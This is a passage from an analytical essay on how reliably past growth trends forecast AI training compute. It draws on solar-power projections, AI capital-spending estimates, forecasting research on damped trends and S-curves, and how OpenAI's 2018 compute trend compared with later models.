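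These studies weaken the case that power, data or chips will slow growth before 2030, but they provide much less evidence about whether a lack of money will. Epoch AI left investment decisions out of its 2024 analysis, and in 2025 it expected compute to stay on trend only "as long as investment keeps growing". Rising spending accounts for most of the growth in compute, so this condition assumes most of what a forecaster is trying to predict. Epoch AI supported it by pointing to spending plans that matched the trend until 2028. Growth after that would depend on whether AI could speed up a meaningful fraction of remote work.

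### Solar forecasts that assumed a plateau

Forecasters can also make large errors by expecting a slowdown too early. The best-known example is the solar projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. In early 2016 the agency projected that the world would add 50 GW of solar capacity a year and that growth would level off from 2017, ScienceAlert reported. In its 2018 outlook, the agency projected that annual additions would fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world was adding around 100 GW a year in 2018, and it added 593 GW in 2024.

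| Projection | Projected additions | Actual additions | Actual divided by projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016, for 2018 | About 50 GW | About 100 GW | 2 |
| Early 2016, for 2024 | About 50 GW | 593 GW | 12 |
| 2018, for 2024 | About 100 GW | 593 GW | 6 |

The 2024 figure comes from a column in pv magazine by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland. Their group reviewed every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency had largely underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar.

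In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Koomey examined how the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected solar installations. The agency's central scenario assumed a roughly constant policy environment and kept annual installations near their latest level. Each year the agency raised the starting point to match the new data, then again projected flat installations. Koomey inferred that the IEA treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar power, so that installations would not grow unless governments did more.

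Koomey found two contradictions in this. If policy had produced exponential growth, the same policy should have kept producing it. And the cost of solar panels has historically fallen 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so even constant installations would have made them cheaper and more attractive. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reported that the cost assumptions were also out of date. The Energy Watch Group, a campaigning research network, pointed out that solar had already reached the IEA's assumed 2025–2040 costs in 2015.

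Some earlier projections failed only because they assumed too low a growth rate. Creutzig, writing on Resilience, reports that the IEA predicted solar capacity would grow 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but the actual average was 38%. Over twelve years, that difference makes actual capacity 1.7 to 8 times the projected amount. Greenpeace, which had no reason to play down solar power, underestimated it too.

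Forecasters who expect a shock can also underestimate growth. In May 2020 the IEA expected the pandemic to sharply reduce new wind and solar installations. A year later it had raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021).

The IEA's forecasts held annual solar additions flat, which means predicting that their growth will stop at once, so they don't test a constant-rate projection. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) did extend solar energy's past growth rate, which was 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. At that rate, solar would supply 20% of the world's primary energy by 2027.

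Annual additions were about 50 GW in 2015. If they had grown at the same 42.5% a year, they would have reached about 1,200 GW in 2024, twice the actual figure, because actual growth was about 32% a year. A flat projection of 50 GW was too low by a factor of 12, a much larger error.

Solar power is a famous case because it boomed, so it is a poor guide to how often growth rates persist. It also had more room to grow than AI spending has now. Solar supplied about 0.2% of the world's primary energy in 2014, and at its past growth rate it would have taken more than a decade to reach 20%. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at 1.8% of US GDP, and peak investment in earlier general-purpose technologies at 2–5%. At 70% growth a year, AI investment would exceed 5% of GDP in about two years.

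The IEA still projects roughly flat annual solar additions. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives figures of roughly 540 and 650 GW a year from the 2025 outlook, close to what the world added in 2024.

### Estimates of capital expenditure

Financial analysts have made a similar error about AI. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their average estimate implied that capital expenditure at the largest technology companies would grow about 20% that year. It grew more than 50% in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

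The table below uses annual totals from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* to compare the analysts' figures with a constant-rate projection, which repeats the previous year's growth rate. The analysts' figures for 2024 and 2025 apply 20% growth to the previous year's total, and the 2026 figure is their average estimate from December 2025.

| Year | Analysts, $ billion | Constant rate, $ billion | Spending, $ billion |
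|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 185 | 149 | 241 |
| 2025 | 289 | 377 | 416 |
| 2026 | 527 | 718 | 777 (estimate) |

The constant-rate projection was too low by 9% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, while the analysts were too low by about 30% in both years. The analysts did better in 2024, because spending had fallen from $159 billion to $154 billion in 2023 and projecting that decline forward would have missed the start of the boom. A constant-rate projection fails at both upturns and downturns, and this record includes only an upturn. Three years from a single boom are not enough to show how the method would do on average.

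Estimates of AI capital spending in 2026 rose repeatedly. At the start of 2025, analysts expected about $314 billion. This figure is calculated from the 65% increase that Barton reports in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an article from the investment firm Coatue. The estimate rose to $465 billion by the autumn and $527 billion in December, and Vanguard later put it at $777 billion. These estimates may cover slightly different lists of companies.

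The revisions for individual companies are just as large. Analysts' estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending has risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of the four largest companies' spending in 2025–2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion.

Epoch AI's extrapolation was accurate over a short horizon. In February 2026, Epoch projected first-quarter spending of $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. This was an easy test, because Epoch made the forecast halfway through the quarter, after companies had announced their plans for the year.

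The longer forecasts disagree far more. Vanguard's consensus figures rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, much like the IEA's flat forecasts of solar additions. If spending instead grew 70% a year from $777 billion, it would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2030. Actual solar additions fell between the plateau and the constant-rate projection. For spending, the gap between the two is so large that both could be badly wrong.

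### More chips or higher prices

Higher spending does not always mean more computing power. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI noted that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. After allowing for rising prices, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips would grow only about 35% a year. A forecast that used the 50% revenue growth rate for the number of chips would be 70% too high after five years.

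Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock tripled in 2025, so the extra money spent that year bought more computing power. The analysts who underestimated spending therefore also underestimated how much hardware would be added.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Vanguard's figures show spending growing by 87%, faster than in 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year, so it does not seem to have sped up with spending. The price of renting a chip for an hour had also risen about 30% by May. Some of the additional money may be paying higher prices, and some may be going into land, buildings and power equipment for chips that will arrive later. Only the second use adds to future compute, so a forecast needs to separate the two.

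Deliveries of some chips have still increased quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing capacity doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Forecasts of electricity use, which do not depend on chip prices, have also risen. In March, Goldman Sachs' *AI/Data Center Power Demand* (2026) raised its forecast of growth in data centre power demand between 2023 and 2030 from 175% to 220%. This increases expected demand in 2030 by about 16%, while Goldman Sachs raised its spending forecast for the four largest companies by 18%. The two forecasts cover different companies and periods, but the similar increases suggest that much of the increase in the spending forecast represents physical capacity.

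## What forecasting research finds about extrapolated trends

Forecasting researchers have tested extrapolated trends on thousands of economic series and dozens of technologies. Straight-line extrapolations of business and economic data have tended to overshoot at longer horizons, while extrapolations of technology costs have shown no clear bias for about the first decade. Neither set of tests covered purchases that grow several-fold a year, as purchases of AI compute do, so the results apply only partly to AI compute.

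### Damped trends

In 1982 the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published the results of a competition between 21 automatic forecasting methods. They withheld the most recent part of each of 1,001 time series and checked how well the methods forecast it. Methods that extended a straight-line trend typically overshot at long horizons. Everette Gardner, an analyst for the US Navy, worried about the same error in forecasts of demand for spare parts, where it usually leads to excess stock.

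Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, therefore let the trend fade as the forecast reaches further ahead:

forecast h steps ahead = level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

The level is a smoothed estimate of the current value, the slope is a smoothed estimate of the recent change per step, and φ is the fraction of the slope that carries over from one step to the next. If φ is 1, every step adds the full slope and the forecast is a straight line. If φ is below 1, each step adds less than the one before, and the forecast levels off at level + slope × φ/(1 − φ). With a level of 100, a slope of 10 and φ of 0.9, the damped forecast is 109 after one step and 137 after five, and it never passes 190, while the straight line reaches 150 after five steps and 200 after ten.

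For each series, Gardner and McKenzie chose the φ that would have given the smallest squared errors in past one-step-ahead forecasts. This φ is near 1 when the trend is steady and lower when it is erratic. They used the same 1,001 series, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. Most were company sales, industry sales or macroeconomic statistics. The forecasts reached six years, eight quarters or 18 months ahead.

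| Steps ahead | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, damped | Median error, straight line | Median error, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| All horizons | 18.1% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 8.4% |

Damping helped most at 12 and 18 steps ahead. Only the monthly series had forecasts that long, so these gains apply to forecasts of a year to a year and a half. At six steps ahead, damping lowered the mean error but not the median error.

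These are absolute percentage errors, which measure the size of a miss but not its direction. They also penalise high forecasts more than low ones. A forecast of four times the outcome has an error of 300%, while one of a quarter of the outcome has an error of 75%. Damping lowers any rising forecast, so part of its advantage in mean error may come from how the competition measured error.

Even so, the result has held up. Makridakis's third competition used 3,003 series and reached conclusions similar to those of the first two, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. Gardner wrote in a later review, *Exponential smoothing*, that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. *Why the damped trend works* attributes this to the fitting of φ, which amounts to choosing automatically among methods ranging from a random walk with no trend to a fixed trend.

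AI compute most resembles the series that damping helped least. Gardner and McKenzie examined 111 of the series more closely, including 20 yearly ones, most of which had a strong trend. Their method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series and was about as accurate on them as the straight line. It damped more than 70% of the time in the quarterly and monthly data, where trends were far more erratic.

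A commercial system by the forecaster Lewandowski damped the trend in every series, and more so in noisy ones. It had the best median accuracy in the original competition but poor mean accuracy, because a few of its errors were extremely large. Its long-range forecasts fell well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

Frontier training compute has grown steadily for years, so a damping parameter φ fitted to past growth would probably be close to 1, and the damped forecast would be almost the same as a constant-rate projection. Forecasters can still damp the trend in the logarithm of compute, but they would have to base φ on something else, such as limits on spending.

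The competitions give some reason to expect overshoot at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie's trends were straight lines on a linear scale, while a projection with a constant growth rate curves upward. On series where straight lines overshot, exponential curves with the same starting slope would have overshot by more. But typical errors in these data were 10–25%, whereas if compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, a projection that assumed 5x would be 100% too high after one year. Forecasters can't estimate how likely such a fall is from evidence about monthly sales.

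### Costs of technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond tested constant-rate projections on technologies including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels, chemicals and household appliances. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with a permanent effect. Under this assumption, the best forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average past rate of change.

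If the shocks are independent and their standard deviation is K, a forecast h years ahead that uses the last m yearly changes has

expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from estimating the drift from a short record. If m is 5, the second term exceeds the first after five years. The formula treats K as known, and the error is somewhat larger when K must also be estimated.

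Farmer and Lafond then tested the model by forecasting from each past year, using only the previous six years of costs. They made every forecast the data allowed, 6,391 for horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The model fitted well once they allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next.

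Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in forecasts of technological progress at horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test. Errors also shrank as they used more years of data, up to the maximum they tried, 16 yearly changes. This supports extrapolating from a long-run growth rate rather than the latest one.

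The errors were large even without a bias. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logarithms. AI chips' performance per dollar has been growing 1.49x a year, which implies a K of about 0.32. A forecast based on five yearly changes, using the carry-over that best fitted the data, would typically miss by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 3 after four years and 10 after ten. It would be about equally likely to be too high or too low.

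Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies may have made cost trends look more persistent than they are. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, leaving 53. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working partway through one of those records would not have had the later data needed to exclude that technology.

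The study also covers costs, not the quantities people bought, and costs can keep falling even if annual spending stays flat. The study therefore supports extending the trend in chip price-performance, which accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale, but not the trend in spending, which accounts for most of the rest.

### Why an S-curve does not solve the problem

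Forecasters who expect growth to stop often replace the exponential with an S-curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the growth rate of a quantity y is

growth rate = k × (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The inflection point, after which yearly additions shrink, comes when y reaches half of L. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why early data rarely reveal the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, and the curve is almost the same for any high ceiling.

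Suppose training compute began growing at 5x a year on a logistic curve and has now reached a tenth of its ceiling. Its logarithmic growth rate would be 10% lower than at the start, so compute would be growing about 4.3x a year. That is still within the 4x to 6x range that Epoch AI gives for the trend since 2020, so a forecaster could easily miss the slowdown. Four years later, compute would be within 2% of the ceiling, at about ten times its present level, and a projection that assumed continued growth of 4.3x a year would be more than 30 times too high.

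Even perfect data on past growth may not show where a trend will level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows. Curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 are identical until the first reaches 0.5. AI compute could behave this way if a limit on spending has no effect until developers come close to it.

Sandberg and colleagues also ran 500 trials on simulated data. In each, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, the last taken when the curve had reached 27% of its true ceiling of 1. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more reliable than it would be in a real forecast, because the uncertainty in each trial was much larger. They also assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

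#### Ceilings that rise with the data

When an S-curve is fitted to growth data, the estimated ceiling tends to be too low. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied the Bass model, an S-curve that marketing researchers use to forecast the adoption of new products. The ceiling in this model is the size of the market, and the estimate is often close to the number of people who have already adopted the product. Across twelve innovations, the estimate rose by roughly 5% for each 10% rise in the number of adopters. The estimate also rose with the number of adopters in simulated data that followed the model, and in conditions typical of marketing it could be 20% too low.

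Facebook had 750 million users in July 2011. Cauwels and Sornette (2011), in *Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, showed that an exponential fitted to its past growth would pass the world's population before the end of 2012. The last two user counts were already below the exponential, and a logistic curve fitted the record much better. The logistic curve gave a ceiling of 840 million users, with a "high growth" scenario of 1.11 billion and an "extreme growth" scenario of 1.82 billion, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Facebook had 3.07 billion monthly users at the end of 2023 (Chandler, 2024).

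A forecaster can detect a slowdown well before the data show where growth will stop. Cauwels and Sornette were right that exponential growth had ended, but their main estimate of the ceiling was too low by a factor of 3.7, and their extreme estimate was too low by a factor of 1.7.

Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present. They have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, and Sandberg and colleagues found the same tendency in COVID-19 forecasts. A study published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict 14 million total infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will meet resistance early.

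Researchers have recently disagreed about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially. METR, a research non-profit, has found exponential growth in AI systems' time horizons on software tasks. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The S-curve was closer to the data than METR's exponential, but the paper minimised errors in ordinary units, which gives the newest models most of the weight. It offered the result as a sign of how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reproduced METR's plot with models up to May 2026, and it still showed exponential growth.

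S-curves work much better when fitted late in a period of growth. Debecker and Modis made some 35,000 fits to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb for the likely error applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives the ceiling for US oil from traditional wells to within 2.8%, using data that cover 85% of the curve. Little growth is left to forecast at that point, and the ceiling applies only to oil from that method of extraction.

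A forecaster who uses an S-curve to project AI compute has to estimate the ceiling from something other than the growth data, such as how much investors can spend. The curve then adds only an assumption about how gradually compute approaches that ceiling.

### Assumptions that outlast the facts

Any extrapolation assumes that the causes of past growth will continue. *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* argues that forecasters tend to forget this assumption, or at least do not state it, and so create expectations they cannot meet.

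In *Forecasting* (1978), Ascher reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of US population, the economy, energy, transport and technology, and concluded that accuracy depended more on a forecast's core assumptions than on its method. Ascher coined the term "assumption drag" for continuing to use an assumption after the facts behind it have changed. Forecasters of electricity demand did this when they kept projecting the old growth rate after growth had slowed in the 1970s.

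Forecasters can update their data and still rely on outdated assumptions, an error called assumption drag. If compute growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year and a forecaster corrects the starting level every year but keeps the old growth rate, each one-year forecast will be double the actual level. The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had the same flaw, but they were too low.

Assumption drag can make a forecast too high or too low, depending on which way growth has changed. Projections made in the 1960s of US energy use in 1970 were systematically too low, although their assumptions about economic growth were about right. After the 1973 oil shock, forecasts were too high. According to Berkeley Lab, forecasters failed to foresee how far companies and households would respond to higher prices by adopting more efficient technology.

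Reviews of technology forecasts do not find a general bias towards optimism or pessimism. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. It tested nine attributes of forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

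In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they expected by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* judged that more than half had not occurred by then. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. These figures capture only one kind of error, because they leave out innovations that arrived without being on the list.

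Forecasts of a technology can be biased in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They list shared information, herding and vested interests among the possible sources of bias in expert opinion. All three could bias projections of AI compute, since many rely on the same few datasets and on the spending plans of companies that want to attract investment.

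### Growth rates that attract attention

Extrapolations can be biased upward even when the underlying growth rate stays the same, because of regression to the mean. People usually choose to extrapolate a trend because it has grown unusually fast, and an unusually high measurement is more likely than an average one to include some good luck. The luck does not carry over, so later growth tends to be lower than the measured rate.

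Suppose 20 technologies all have an underlying growth rate of 2x a year, and each rate is estimated from a short record with a standard error of 0.18 in natural log units. On average, the technology with the highest estimate will appear to be growing 2.8x a year. A forecaster who extrapolates that estimate will overshoot by a factor of almost four after four years, even though the underlying growth rate hasn't changed.

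The errors in this example are realistic. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between speed and noise implies that, for a technology whose cost falls by 40% a year, a rate estimated from five yearly changes would have a standard error of about 0.18. The fastest trends in their data were also among the least certain. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling by about 57% a year, but the data covered only 12 yearly changes and the shocks were very large, so one standard error either way gives a range of 45% to 66%.

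The backtests by Farmer and Lafond do not correct for the bias that comes from choosing trends because their recent progress looked remarkable. Farmer and Lafond made a forecast for every technology in every possible year, whether or not its recent progress stood out. They found little bias across all those forecasts, but the ones that someone would have made because progress looked remarkable could still be biased substantially upward. Forecasters know at the time why a trend attracted attention, so they can allow for this bias beforehand.

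The usual correction moves the measured rate towards the average of comparable cases:

expected rate = average rate + r × (measured rate − average rate)

Growth rates are expressed as logarithms, and r is the share of the variation between measured rates that reflects lasting differences. Suppose comparable technologies grow 2x a year on average and one has a measured rate of 5x. If r is 0.9, its expected rate is 4.6x, and a projection based on 5x a year would be 1.4 times too high after four years. If r is 0.5, the expected rate is 3.2x, and the projection would be about six times too high.

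For AI compute, r depends on what counts as luck. Measurement error contributes little to that luck, because Epoch AI's estimates of the long-run trend are similar. But a temporary investment boom would lower r, even if the growth it produced were measured precisely. The choice of comparable cases matters just as much, because the average growth rate of all new technologies is far below that of the few that attracted hundreds of billions of dollars.

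## How earlier projections of AI training compute turned out

The earliest projections of AI training compute were far too high. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, estimated that the largest amounts of computation used to train well-known systems had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. OpenAI later gave the doubling time as 3.4 months. Three years after publication, the largest training runs were far below that trend. Growth had settled at 4x to 5x a year, and projections at that rate were much more accurate, at least until 2025.

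### The trend of 2018

OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough detail to estimate that compute. Picking cases because they are unusually large tends to inflate a trend. When a paper fully described the network, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, respectively. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

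Much of the growth came from using more chips. AlexNet's developers used two graphics processors. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and a later one, Neural Architecture Search, used 800. Specialised chips such as Google's TPUs also helped, as did training methods that let more chips work in parallel.

OpenAI saw several reasons for the trend in training compute to continue. Start-ups were designing AI chips, and the largest runs still used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars. Companies used most of their neural-network compute to serve users and could move some of it to training. But OpenAI also expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. It concluded that the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that no one should be confident it would end in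 the short term.

That is a warning against ruling out growth, with no number to check. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a firmer prediction at a US House committee hearing in mid-2018. He said of the trend, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years", using only proven hardware. At tenfold growth a year, that would be a 100,000-fold increase. Carey, who quoted the remark, called it bold because he expected private budgets to run out sooner.

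In OpenAI's data, which it later extended back to 1959, training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The field's booms and busts hardly affected this growth. It amounted to only 1.4x a year, which cheaper chips could provide without any increase in budgets. According to Epoch AI, most of the growth since 2010 has come from higher spending, so a loss of funding could slow growth much more now than it did then.

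### How large the error was

The system that used the most compute in OpenAI's data was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from May 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute therefore grew by less than one doubling between the two systems, while the trend implied nine doublings over those 2.6 years.

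GPT-3 was still the largest known training run in early 2021, when it was roughly 100 times below OpenAI's trend line for compute. A run on the trend line would have cost perhaps $200 million to $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 5.4 years after AlphaGo Zero and a few months before Brockman's five years were up. Growth of tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero gives

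1.6 × 10²³ × 10^5.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the projection was about 2,000 times too high. Training compute grew 2.4x a year between the two models.

The size of the overshoot depends heavily on the starting point and the assumed growth rate. The table below compares several projections with the same estimate for GPT-4.

| Starting point | Assumed growth a year | Projection for March 2023 (FLOP) | Overshoot |
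|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 11.5x (doubling in 3.4 months) | 9 × 10²⁸ | 4,400 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 10x | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5x | 1 × 10²⁷ | 50 |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 10x | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 700 |
| OpenAI's trend line, early 2021 | 10x | 3 × 10²⁷ | 150 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 10x | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 9 |

AlphaGo Zero inflates the apparent error because it used far more compute than the trend at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018. Counting back from GPT-4 at that rate gives about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP for October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used about 19 times as much. The rest of the error, a factor of about 110, comes from assuming annual growth of 10x instead of 4.2x.

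If a forecaster had started again from GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the tenfold growth rate, the projection would still have been nine times too high in less than three years. Keeping the old rate would have been a case of assumption drag.

### Why growth slowed

Two Go-playing systems distorted estimates of the growth trend. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much training compute as anything before it, and AlphaGo Zero roughly doubled that in October. Most of this compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Both systems came near the end of the period OpenAI studied, which made its trend steeper. In a record that runs into the 2020s, they make the growth after 2017 look slower.

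In 2024, Epoch AI examined the slowdown using models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. A single exponential fitted from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth of 5.3x a year. Allowing the growth rate to change around the start of 2018 fits the data better, and did so in all 1,000 random resamplings. After that change, estimated growth was 4.2x a year without the two AlphaGo systems (90% confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x) and 3.3x with them. If the fit also allows a sudden jump in compute, these estimates rise to 4.8x and 4.4x, respectively. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore strong, but the estimated rate afterward depends on whether to include the AlphaGo systems and whether to allow a jump, and reasonable analysts could differ on both.

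Epoch AI's 2022 analysis had already found slower growth among the largest models after 2016, while notable models as a whole had grown about 4x a year since 2010. These data are also consistent with ordinary research never having slowed. In that case, a few well-funded projects began to use far more compute than everyone else around the end of 2015, and OpenAI's trend combined them with ordinary models, so a single jump in budgets looked like faster growth. Continued growth of tenfold a year, as projected, would then have required repeated jumps of a similar size.

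Epoch AI offers an explanation for the slowdown around 2018, though it is not confident in it. In the early 2010s, researchers trained on much less hardware than they could have obtained. When they found that larger networks gave better results, they could increase compute quickly by using more of the chips already available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, so growth slowed. The chip counts in OpenAI's post fit this explanation. They rise from two processors to 800, a 400-fold increase, and a second increase of that size would have required 320,000. OpenAI first trained a model on more than 100,000 in 2026, according to an interview with Brockman quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

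Growth in the training compute of language models later slowed in a similar way. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, because they started small and gained on the largest systems of other kinds. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year around the middle of 2020, when GPT-3 reached the scale of the largest AI systems of any kind.

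The slowdown did not require a fall in investment or a shortage of chips, so a forecaster who watched only for a funding crisis would have missed it. Training GPT-3 cost about as much as training AlphaGo Zero. Spending on the largest training run levelled off for a few years at an amount many companies could afford, and later rose to around $500 million for Grok 4.

The overshoot in the 2018 case was enormous partly because the trend began when training runs were tiny. Developers had used up that easy growth by 2020, so the case provides little evidence about how likely a similar fall in the growth rate is from 5x a year. It does show the danger of extending a growth rate without asking whether the source of that growth can be repeated.

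### Projecting GPT-4 from GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked which growth rates in training compute would have led from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2023. GPT-4 came 2.8 years after GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year over that period gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and 5x gives 2.7 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, the same rates give about 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵.

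Epoch AI measured the trend of 4x to 5x annual growth in training compute with data up to May 2024, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which forecasters in 2020 did not have. To see what an earlier forecaster would have found, it repeated the measurement with only models from before GPT-3. Training compute for all notable models had grown 3.2x a year since 2010, and for frontier models it had grown 6.9x a year.

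Growth of 3.2x a year gives 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4, which is too low by a factor of 2.6. Growth of 6.9x a year, the frontier rate, gives 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 3.3, and the overshoot reaches a factor of about five by Gemini Ultra's release. A forecaster projecting the largest models would naturally have chosen the frontier rate and overshot. The geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7x, would have come very close, but a forecaster in 2020 had no particular reason to average them.

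Even the 6.9x projection was far more accurate than one at OpenAI's tenfold rate. It drew on a longer record and selected systems by a fixed rule, counting the ten largest models at any time. The result agrees with Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer records reduce forecast errors. But the test is very small, with one starting model and two later models released nine months apart in the same boom.

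### The warning of 2022

In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that compute could not keep growing as fast as it had over the previous decade, and that a slowdown might already have begun. It pointed out that training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors that was hard to manage. CSET thought developers almost certainly could not overcome all of these problems well enough to maintain the earlier rate of growth.

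CSET was right that growth would slow from OpenAI's trend of tenfold a year, and the slowdown had already begun several years earlier. But CSET also reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading model of 2012, which works out to only 5x to 6x a year over nearly eight years. Epoch AI puts growth since 2020 at 4x to 5x a year, so by this measure growth has slowed only slightly.

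Anyone who took CSET's warning to mean that compute would soon level off would have been much further off than someone who projected growth of 5x a year. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. CSET identified real obstacles but did not say at what scale they would stop developers from increasing compute.

Developers also found ways around limits on computing power. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that no single cluster had enough compute to train that model, so OpenAI had to spread the work over several, "aiming for another 10x jump". CSET had expected better algorithms and hardware to partly offset slower growth in compute, and advised governments to invest in skilled researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Algorithms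 did improve, but the leading companies also kept outspending one another.

### The largest training runs of 2025 and 2026

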